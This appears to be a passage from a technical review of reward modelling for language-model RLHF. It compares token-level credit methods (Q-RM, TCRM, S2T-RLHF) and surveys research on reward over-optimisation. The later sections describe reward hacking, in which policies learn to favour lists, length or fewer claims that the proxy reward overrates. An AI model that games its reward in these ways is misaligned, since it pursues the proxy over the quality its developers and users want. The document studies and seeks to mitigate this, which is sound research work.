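Chen and colleagues set β to 0.2 and γ to 2. With these values, the predicted probability that the preferred response wins is only 0.12 when the two means are equal, and it reaches 0.5 only when the means differ by 10. The argument that these logits can stand in for action values has four steps.

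1. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied choices, the log-probability that the ideal policy gives a token, times a constant, equals the token's action value minus the value of the prefix.
2. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalising term, which sums over every token in the vocabulary. The comparison of two responses therefore contains both logits and normalising terms.
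3. The normalising term equals the largest logit at that position plus a remainder. The remainder lies between zero and the policy's entropy, a measure of how undecided the policy is. If the ideal policy is nearly deterministic, the remainder almost vanishes.
4. The largest logits are still there, along with a term that depends on the lengths of the two responses. Chen and colleagues replace all of this with the constant γ.

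To test the near-determinism assumption in step 3, they measured the entropy of Llama-2-70B-Chat on solutions to GSM8K problems. The average was 0.078, compared with 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. This supports the assumption for mathematics, where few next tokens are acceptable, but it may not hold for essays, which can continue well in many ways.

Step 4 is harder to justify. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, but it raises the response's average logit and so changes how well the model fits the label. The model can therefore fit a label by raising the logits at every position after a good choice, without raising the logit of the choice itself. Training that weights each token by its own logit would then give that choice no extra weight.

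Whether this happens has to be tested, and the results on mathematics were good. Chen and colleagues collected 108 responses per problem from nine models and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. They trained several reward models on these pairs, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model, and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, which was 45.33% before reinforcement learning.

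| Reward model | With PPO | With REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model, one score per response | 46.74% | 48.58% |
| ABC | 46.72% | 45.81% |
| Implicit model, right-or-wrong loss | 47.00% | 46.70% |
| Implicit model, DPO loss | 48.03% | 47.55% |
| Averaged token scores, as in Yang and colleagues | 48.53% | 47.08% |
| Q-RM | 52.59% | 53.28% |

With PPO, Q-RM beats the outcome model by 5.85 points, but the PPO settings put the outcome model at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per token instead of the usual 1. At 0.9, a reward at the end of a response shrinks to about 0.5% of its size 50 tokens earlier, so it has almost no effect on how the model learns the opening steps of a solution. Q-RM's advantage is each token's logit minus the value model's prediction, with no discount.

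RLOO, which compares four responses to each problem and also used the outcome model, is a fairer baseline. It reached 50.25%. Q-RM scored 2.3 points higher than RLOO with PPO and 3.0 points higher with REINFORCE.

The advantage was less clear on open-ended requests. With PPO, Q-RM's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.2%, above the outcome model's 24.5% but below the 28.9% for averaged token scores. The standard errors were about 1.4 points. With REINFORCE, Q-RM had the highest win rate at 29.3%, compared with 26.4% for the outcome model.

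Chen and colleagues also compared Q-RM with a step-level reward model trained on PRM800K, a large set of solution steps labelled by humans. On MATH, the policy trained with Q-RM peaked at 31.6%, and the policy trained with the step-level model peaked at 28.2%. The two reward models learned from different solutions as well as different kinds of label, so this result doesn't show that comparisons of whole solutions make better training data than step labels.

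On held-out pairs of GSM8K solutions, the outcome model and the DPO model both identified the right solution more often than Q-RM did, but the policies trained with them solved fewer problems. The discount can't be the whole explanation, since REINFORCE gave the same ranking, with 72.1% of GSM8K problems solved under Q-RM and 67.6% under the outcome model. Pairwise accuracy depends on the average of a response's token scores, while training uses each score separately, so errors that cancel out in the average can still push individual tokens the wrong way. Choosing a reward model by pairwise accuracy alone may therefore lead to a worse policy.

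Q-RM still led when the reward model and the policy both had 8 billion parameters. But Chen and colleagues recommend using a larger reward model, because judging single tokens is harder than judging whole responses.

### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

Q-RM estimates the value of a choice. A reward model could instead learn the value of a prefix, which is the score the finished response will probably get. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trains a model to do this by adding two terms to the ordinary preference loss, without changing the architecture or the data. The method is called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM).

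loss = preference loss + 0.01 × look-ahead loss + 0.1 × smoothness loss

look-ahead loss = sum over all earlier positions of (prefix score − final score)²

smoothness loss = sum over all tokens of (score before the token − score after it)²

The last two terms apply to both the preferred and the rejected response. Training treats the later score in each bracket as fixed, so the earlier score moves towards it.

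The look-ahead loss pushes a prefix's score toward the expected final score, because the mean is the guess with the smallest average squared error. Suppose half the responses that begin "The capital is" end with a score of 1.2 and half with 0.2. A prefix score of 1.2 would have an average squared error of 0.5, while the mean, 0.7, has an error of 0.25, the lowest possible.

The smoothness loss produces the same result one token at a time. Training moves the score just before the last token towards the average of the final scores that follow it. It moves the score one token earlier towards the average of those averages, which is again the expected final score, and so on back to the beginning. If training moved the later scores too, each score would settle halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. The scores would then be smoother but would no longer predict the final score.

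The two losses match the two standard ways to train PPO's value model. The look-ahead loss corresponds to Monte Carlo learning, which learns from the final result, and the smoothness loss to temporal-difference learning, which learns from the next prediction. Like a value model's prediction, a TCRM prefix score is an expectation that depends on who writes the rest of the response, and in TCRM the training data determine that expectation.

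Almost every long prefix also occurs only once in a set of comparisons, so the model can't average over many endings of the same text and has to generalise from similar ones. In Nikulkov's tests, it did this imperfectly. When a prefix score was high, the final score tended to be even higher, so the predictions were too cautious. The predictions improved as the response went on, but the score often jumped at the last token, because until then the response could still have added something right or wrong.

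### Accuracy halfway through a response

Nikulkov trained reward models on about 72,000 comparisons and tested how often they chose the preferred response when given either the full responses or only the first half of each. The implicit models in the table were trained on the same data with the DPO loss.

| Language model | Full text: ordinary | Full text: implicit | Full text: TCRM | First half: ordinary | First half: implicit | First half: TCRM |
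|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 83.9% | 78.2% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.5% | 79.8% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 75.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 83.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.0% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 83.0% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 92.6% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 93.2% | 83.4% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
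| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93.5% | 82.6% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

The ordinary reward models with up to 8 billion parameters chose between responses at close to chance accuracy when they scored only the first half, which confirms the suspicion that their prefix scores are unreliable. This helps to explain why methods such as RED, which take differences between prefix scores, give uneven results.

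TCRM barely changed accuracy on full responses and raised it sharply at the halfway point, though only the larger models became highly accurate there. Implicit models were more accurate at the halfway point for three of the seven model sizes, all small, but stopped improving as size increased. On full responses, they were about 6 to 11 points less accurate than the ordinary models.

TCRM's accuracy halfway through a response depends on the data. In a separate test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 84.6% on these comparisons, 76.1% on UltraFeedback and 66.1% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. These figures were 6 to 8 points below the same model's accuracy on full responses, while the ordinary model's halfway accuracy stayed below 54% on all three datasets. A TCRM model trained on the first dataset and tested on Anthropic's scored 58.0% halfway and 62.6% at the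 end, so its prefix scores transferred about as poorly as its final scores.

Setting the weights on the extra terms too high can reduce accuracy. With the look-ahead loss alone, a weight of 0.01 gave 77.9% accuracy halfway through responses and 92.7% on full responses, but a weight of 1 cut accuracy on full responses to 72.8%. Nikulkov holds the later score fixed because he thinks this protects final accuracy, but at high weights his reported results show the opposite. With a weight of 0.1, final accuracy was 88.3% with the later score fixed and 90.8% without.

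In one example, Nikulkov asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and scored a response that had 10 in place of 8. The ordinary model's prefix scores fluctuated from token to token. TCRM's score fell sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed.

### Finding the first wrong step

Results on ProcessBench are F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't do well by calling every solution flawed. For this test, Nikulkov trained TCRM on solutions labelled only by their final answers, the same data the implicit models had used.

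| Model | Labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72 billion | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | Steps | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion, trained on PRM800K | Steps | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, TCRM | Final answers | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, implicit, DPO loss | Final answers | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, implicit, right-or-wrong loss | Final answers | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, RLHFlow | Steps | 28.4 |
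| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, ABC | Final answers | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, TCRM | General preferences | 23.7 |

The gap between 44.9 and 78.3 overstates the value of step labels, because the stronger model is nine times as large and started from a language model specialised in mathematics. Models trained on step labels from the 7-billion-parameter version of that language model scored 73.5 and 56.5, but one built on the same Llama 3.1 as TCRM scored only 28.4. The quality of the labels and of the underlying model therefore matters at least as much as whether the labels apply to steps or to whole responses.

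TCRM leads the implicit models by 1.7 points, but the implicit DPO model did better on the easiest problems, from GSM8K. The comparison with ABC is more informative because Nikulkov applied ABC to the attention weights of the TCRM model itself, so both scores come from the same trained network. Its prefix scores located errors far better (44.9) than its attention weights did (24.7).

Training on general preferences gave 23.7, which suggests that ordinary comparisons may not provide good step-level feedback on mathematics. To get that feedback, developers need response-level labels from the same kind of task.

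### One model as both judge and critic in PPO

Because TCRM's prefix scores predict the final score, the reward model can also serve as PPO's value model. Nikulkov tried three arrangements: starting the value model from TCRM and training it as usual, using TCRM unchanged, and adding a small set of trainable parameters (a LoRA adapter) to a frozen TCRM. The policy and the reward model each had 8 billion parameters.

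| Set-up | Peak memory per GPU | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 75.1 GB | 66.4 s |
| TCRM unchanged as value model | 54.8 GB (−27%) | 54.1 s (−19%) |
| TCRM with adapter | 54.9 GB (−27%) | 67.7 s (+2%) |

Gemini 3 Pro chose answers from the policy trained with the adapter version in 33.7% of comparisons and answers from ordinary PPO in 34.3%, a difference that is not statistically significant. The 19% time saving came from the unchanged version, whose quality was measured by a separate reward model. Its score was comparable to ordinary PPO's, and its policy had moved 26% less far from the reference model.

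A standard value model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, whereas TCRM was accurate from the first step, but this didn't lead to better answers. One possible reason is that Nikulkov set PPO's λ to 1. At that setting, the value model only reduces noise, and even a perfect one can't direct credit to the decisive token. The experiment shows that one model can replace two, but not whether TCRM's more accurate prefix scores would improve credit assignment at a lower λ.

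### S2T-RLHF: shares that change during training

The best unit to score may also depend on how noisy the preferences are. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Q-RM, argue that splitting a noisy whole-response score too finely magnifies the reward model's local errors and makes training unstable. They therefore divide the score among sentences first, then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence.

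1. The method deletes one content word from a sentence, and the reward model scores the altered response. It repeats this for up to three words per sentence.
2. A regression relates the changes in score to the changes in the sentence's internal representation, which gives each sentence a direction of influence.
3. A procedure from bargaining theory turns these directions into positive shares that add up to 1. It aims to keep one sentence from taking nearly all the credit.
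4. Within each sentence, a small allocation network gives every token a positive weight, and these weights also add up to 1.
5. The algorithm multiplies the response's advantage by a factor that mixes an equal split with the token's relative weight, after cutting off extreme weights.

In symbols, the last step is:

advantage(t) = advantage of the response × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(weight(t) / average weight)]

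This λ sets the strength of the token weights and is unrelated to PPO's λ. With λ at 0.5 and a cut-off of 2, a token with four times the average weight gets 1.5 times the response's advantage. All the factors are positive, so a false sentence in a good response still gets credit, as it does under ABC.

The reward model stays fixed while the allocation network trains during reinforcement learning on the same loss as the policy. As written in the paper, this loss is the negative of each token's advantage times its log-probability. In a well-scored response, the network can therefore lower the loss by shifting weight to tokens to which the policy already assigns high probability, whether or not they made the response good. The limits in the last step keep the possible harm from this small.

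Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, its answers won about 53% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF and lost about 36.5%, with the rest tied. Against SCAR, which uses Shapley values to divide the score among parts of the response, they won about 48% and lost about 43%.

The comparisons with simpler versions of the method don't clearly favour sentences. With GPT-4o mini as judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by about 19 points but the token-only version by only 7. It also beat ordinary RLHF by 16.5 points, so sentence shares alone seem to have added little to quality. With a reward model as judge, the order reversed: the full method beat the sentence-only version by about 5 points and the token-only version by about 9.

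The case for scoring sentences therefore depends on stability. Early in training, the PPO objective changed by an average of 0.0010 from one checkpoint to the next with the full method and 0.0113 with ordinary RLHF. But the reported standard deviations, 0.013 and 0.034, are larger than the difference between these averages. Chen and colleagues also observed that token-level methods could collapse at high learning rates, which is stronger evidence that scoring smaller parts makes training unstable under aggressive settings.

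Most of the added computation comes from scoring altered responses. A ten-sentence response can need 30 extra runs of the reward model, while RED needs none.

### Better credit, or more information and computation?

These methods use no finer labels, but their gains do not necessarily all come from credit assignment. A larger scoring model, a trained sentence splitter or 30 extra scores per response also add information or computation. Changing the discount factor can affect the result without adding either.

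The wider literature has the same problem. Zhang audited 42 papers on credit assignment for language models, recording details including whether each reported a matched comparator, equal budgets, a separate test of the credit method and the extra resources needed. He declined to rank the methods because the models, data, budgets and checking programs differed too much. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents and multi-agent systems reported repeated training runs. Differences of one or two points, which are common in this field, mean little without a measure of variation between runs. However, the 42 papers are not a random sample, and a method can work even if nobody has repeated the run.

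Zhang says a fair comparison should change only the credit method and keep the same base model, data, optimiser, number of sampled responses, task version and checking program. The Q-RM experiments come close for the reward models, which shared a base model and training data. They fall short in the PPO settings. They also fall short in tuning, because Chen, Yang and colleagues searched for good values of Q-RM's own parameters but took those of the competing methods from earlier papers. The comparison using REINFORCE is not affected by the discount, and Q-RM's 4.7-point lead over the outcome model there is decent evidence that token scores helped with mathematics.

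TCRM gives the clearest evidence about the reward model itself, because it changed only the loss and kept the same labels and network size. Its higher halfway accuracy must therefore have come from information in the comparisons that the ordinary loss left unused. In the same study, the policy reached equal quality with fewer resources.

An easy control for all of these methods would be to shuffle the token or sentence rewards within each response and train again, as in the MRTPO experiments on database queries. Any loss of quality must then come from putting the rewards in the wrong places.

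The simplest use of extra computation is to sample more responses and score each one as a whole, and even accurate credit for parts of a response may not improve training more than that. Zhang found no systematic study of how to divide a fixed budget between the two, but conjectures that finer credit becomes the better use of computation as responses grow longer. In one comparison on short mathematical solutions, a policy that wrote one response per problem and learned from Q-RM's token scores beat RLOO, which wrote four and learned from whole-response scores.

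## Stress tests: how reliable the training signal is under optimisation

Researchers study over-optimisation by training against one reward model and checking the results with a better judge. Larger reward models, more data and ensembles delay when quality starts to fall, but an ensemble keeps any error that its members share. A reward model's pairwise accuracy is a good guide to how well it picks among finished responses, but not to how well it trains a policy. Finer signals can be easier to exploit than a single score, especially when the rewards for separate steps are summed.

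### A gold reward model in place of people

Paying people to judge responses at every stage of training would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model instead. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

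Gao and colleagues optimised with PPO, which changes the policy itself, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved from the initial policy by the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, taken over the responses the method outputs. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000.

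With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

gain with best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gain with PPO = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α is the rate at which optimisation improves the responses, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses, and falls to zero at d = 4. Halving β would double both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

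Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects equally for both, so quality still rises, but half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, the proxy's errors must be larger or more systematic in the kind of text that optimisation favours.

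PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is not useful for comparing the two methods. PPO also reached a higher peak gold score. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

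Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of gold scores. The formula has half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not reduce over-optimisation.

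### What more parameters and more labels buy

Optimising against larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could fit every size of reward model with the same α, so larger models did better because their β was smaller. Making the policy larger had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points.

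Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more data helped. Training on four times as many comparisons gave much better results, but making four passes over the same comparisons did no better than making one. They found no clean formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that the gain over the initial policy is at most

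σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among responses and p is the share of responses that are relevant to any one request. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM could answer a new request. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average, which gives the second limit. If 1,000 relevant responses limit the gain, doubling it would take a trillion. The formula also implies that a developer should let the policy move further as the data grow, but only in proportion to the logarithm of M.

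The proof assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about the quality of another. Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so Aouad and colleagues tested the formula experimentally. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for the square root in √(ln M). For the larger proxies, statistical tests did favour √(ln M).

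These tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement learning without training a policy. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding requests, each with 300 comparisons, so a developer who instead collects more comparisons on the same requests may see a different curve.

### How an ensemble combines its members

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the scores of an ensemble's members into one number:

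mean = average of the members' scores

worst case = lowest of the members' scores

uncertainty penalty = average − λ × variance of the members' scores

The last two lower the reward when members disagree, because disagreement suggests that at least one of them is wrong. The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with λ at 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five members | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty penalty |
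|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, and one member detects it | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.68 |
| Sound | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Bad, and no member detects it | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks the first response above the sound one, but the two cautious rules put them in the right order. All three rules rank the last response highest.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula:

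combined score = −β × ln(average of exp(−score / β))

This is the soft minimum again, apart from a constant, now taken over ensemble members instead of tokens. A very large β gives the mean, and a very small one gives the lowest score. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the formula reduces to the uncertainty penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The penalty can overshoot when the distribution is far from normal. With λ at 2, the first response in the table would score −1.48, below every member's score. Hahami and colleagues also point out that estimating the variance from five members gives a typical error of about 71%.

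The arbitrary zero point of reward models is a problem here too. If one member's scores all lie 3 points below the others', the worst-case rule will nearly always return that member's score, and the other four will have almost no effect. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small loss that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

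Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's experiment with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. With best-of-n and error-free labels, all three rules raised final gold scores by up to about 30% over the average single proxy. With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only with a small added penalty for drifting (weight 0.01). With a single reward model, stopping over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which considerably reduced performance.

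### Errors that all members share

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. If every pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, an ensemble of J members is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, connect this formula to optimisation by bounding how much the ensemble overrates the response it selects. The table gives the bound for the best of 1,000 responses, in units of one member's typical error.

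| Members | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent members | Most the choice is overrated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.5 between members, enlarging an ensemble from five to a hundred helps little. Disagreement among members does not reveal an error they all share. If all members overrate confident-sounding answers by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if confidence made answers better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so detecting a shared error requires an outside check. A single stronger judge is an imperfect check, because its own random errors look like an error common to the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab recommend two checks of different kinds, such as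 a program and a separate reward model.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that much of the shared error comes from the language model underneath. They pretrained five copies of the T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences. The resulting 25 reward models were nearly indistinguishable on ordinary test pairs, with accuracies of 71.4% give or take 0.8 points for the largest size on summaries. Under optimisation they diverged. Models built on a different pretrained copy gave the selected responses much lower scores than models that shared one with the selector. The practical effect on best-of-64 summaries, scored by a larger reward model, was modest:

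| Reward model | Share of summaries better than the initial policy's |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five members, same pretrained base | 87.3% |
| Five members, different pretrained bases | 90.0% |

The choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of members, and the plain mean was usually at or near the top.

Even the more diverse ensembles did not prevent some exploits. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only 8% of the preferred answers in the training data were lists. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Coste and colleagues had reported that ensembles could eliminate over-optimisation, but their labels came from a gold model. Eisenstein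 and colleagues used human preferences, so their more pessimistic result is probably the better guide to practice.

The amount of over-optimisation measured also depended on the judge. It was lower with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences than with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on them. A gold model that shares the proxy's errors will make training look safer than it is.

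### The price of caution, and a bottleneck instead

Training and running five separate reward models takes five times as much compute as one, and storing them takes five times the space. At 8 billion parameters and two bytes per parameter, they take up 80 GB instead of 16 GB. Pretraining five base models takes far more compute still, and few developers could do it at the size of current models.

Ensembles need less compute when their members share most of their parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with several scoring heads on one network, ensembles of LoRA adapters, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models into one. An earlier comparison found that adapters were more effective against over-optimisation than multiple heads. Averaging parameters leaves only one model to run, but it removes the separate scores needed to measure disagreement. All these methods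 make members more alike, which is the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified.

A developer can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), some reward models predict a variance along with the score, and others treat the weights of the scoring layer as uncertain and calculate how much the score could vary. The second approach takes one pass through the network and a small matrix calculation. It accounts for uncertainty only in the scoring layer, so it can miss a flaw in the base model's representation of the text.

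An information bottleneck limits what the reward model can use in the first place. *InfoRM* (2024) passes each response's internal representation through a noisy layer before scoring it and trains with an extra term:

loss = preference loss + c × information the layer keeps about the text

Each detail the model keeps adds to the loss, so it should drop whatever doesn't help to predict the labels. In principle, it would then ignore features like the lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. But if annotators really preferred long answers, the model would still favour them, because length helps to predict the annotators' choices. *InfoRM* also uses the layer to detect over-optimisation, because over-optimised responses tend to show up there as outliers.

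### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training value

Pairwise accuracy weights every mistake equally, but mistakes among the highest-scoring responses matter more under optimisation. Suppose one reward model ranks responses perfectly except that it reverses the order of the best tenth, and another reverses only the worst tenth. Both are 99% accurate, because only one random pair in a hundred falls entirely within the reversed tenth. When each model chooses from 1,000 responses, the second picks the best one, while the first picks the worst of the top tenth, near the 90th percentile. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) studies artificial errors of this kind and concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from mistakes among the highest-scoring responses. With such mistakes, the win rate looks acceptable at small distances from the initial policy and collapses at larger ones.

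Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that these gaps affect the speed of training. For example, a policy might give three responses equal probability, with a separate adjustable logit for each.

| | Good response | Middling response | Bad response | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance of scores |
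|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| Reward model A | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 |
| Reward model B | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 |

Each policy-gradient step changes a response's logit by its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. True quality therefore initially rises in proportion to

sum over responses of probability² × (quality − average quality) × (score − average score)

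which is 0.0011 for model A and 0.05 for model B. The less accurate model trains the policy 45 times as fast at the start, because it clearly separates the good response from the rest. Razin and colleagues prove a general version: the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. A thousandfold drop in variance thus raises this minimum time tenfold.

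Much of the gap in this example comes from scale. Under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation within each group, model A would be slightly faster than model B. The main experiments used RLOO, which does not do this. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on a common overall scale before training, so the remaining differences were in how well each one separated the responses that this particular policy was likely to write.

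One experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and ArmoRM as the gold model. A reward model that ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but gave them scores that were closer together, improved the policy much more slowly than proxies whose accuracy on the policy's own responses was only 59% to 66%. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself, but the gains from proxies levelled off sooner, and proxies could eventually make the policy worse.

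Across six reward models, the improvement in gold score after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores, −0.40 with its accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. The negative correlation means little, because there were only six models and one was built to be accurate but slow to train against. The results better support the conclusion that both variance and accuracy matter. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised its own score most, but it was too inaccurate for this gain to carry over to the gold score. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

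### What RewardBench 2 predicts

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between accuracy and training on a larger scale. The benchmark has 1,865 requests in six areas, from factual accuracy to safety. In most areas, a reward model has to pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The "Ties" section has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a reward model prefers every right answer to every wrong one, without strong favourites among the right ones.

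The benchmark worked well for best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, its score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses on seven other tests. This fits a proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, where only the ranking matters.

The results were different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train the same policy with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and the weakest reward models improved it least. But reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. Some of the top-scoring reward models hardly helped. These had started from a different version of the language model than the policy had, or had learned from different kinds of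 requests. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

They reported the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline. Their results therefore show how much a policy can improve by training on a reward model, but give little evidence of how long the reward model stays reliable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training. Similarly, Q-RM trained better policies than more accurate reward models did.

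### Noisy labels and biased labels

Random mistakes in response-level labels mostly increase the number of labels needed. If annotators mislabel a quarter of all pairs at random, a response that everyone prefers wins 75% of its comparisons instead of all of them. The preferred response still wins more often than not, but its margin over 50% is halved, so a close pair needs about four times as many labels for the same certainty.

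Coste and colleagues found that mislabelling 25% of pairs, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree, made single reward models much easier to over-optimise. Ensembles also became more useful, raising final gold scores under best-of-n by up to about 75% over single models, compared with 30% when the labels were clean. Averaging the members' scores no longer prevented a decline, but the worst-case rule and the uncertainty penalty still did.

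Aouad and colleagues drew noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. The peak gold score still grew roughly with √(ln M), though the fit was looser, explaining 95% to 96% of the variation. These reversals fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm. Careless annotators also get clear cases wrong, so their error rate is not comparable with this 33.6%.

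A consistent bias is worse, because more labels only reinforce it. In the data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the source. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble of reward models, both the length of the summaries and the longest passage they shared with the source had doubled. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as members are added to an ensemble, the learned policy converges to the optimal policy for their average reward, so if that average is biased, the learned policy is too.

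Fresh labels on the policy's latest responses can correct errors that the original data did not expose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), when a proxy learned only the numerical scores of an expert model, the policy over-optimised it within 200 training steps after every update. A proxy that also learned to reproduce the expert's written feedback was much more robust to over-optimisation. Both proxies learned from judgements of whole responses, so the improvement came from the written feedback rather than from labels on smaller parts of the response.

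### One score, several checks or many small rewards

A reward's design determines which weaknesses a policy can exploit. A policy optimised against a single learned score drifts towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, such as length or lists. This drift is gradual and often visible in simple statistics, which is how Eisenstein and colleagues found it.

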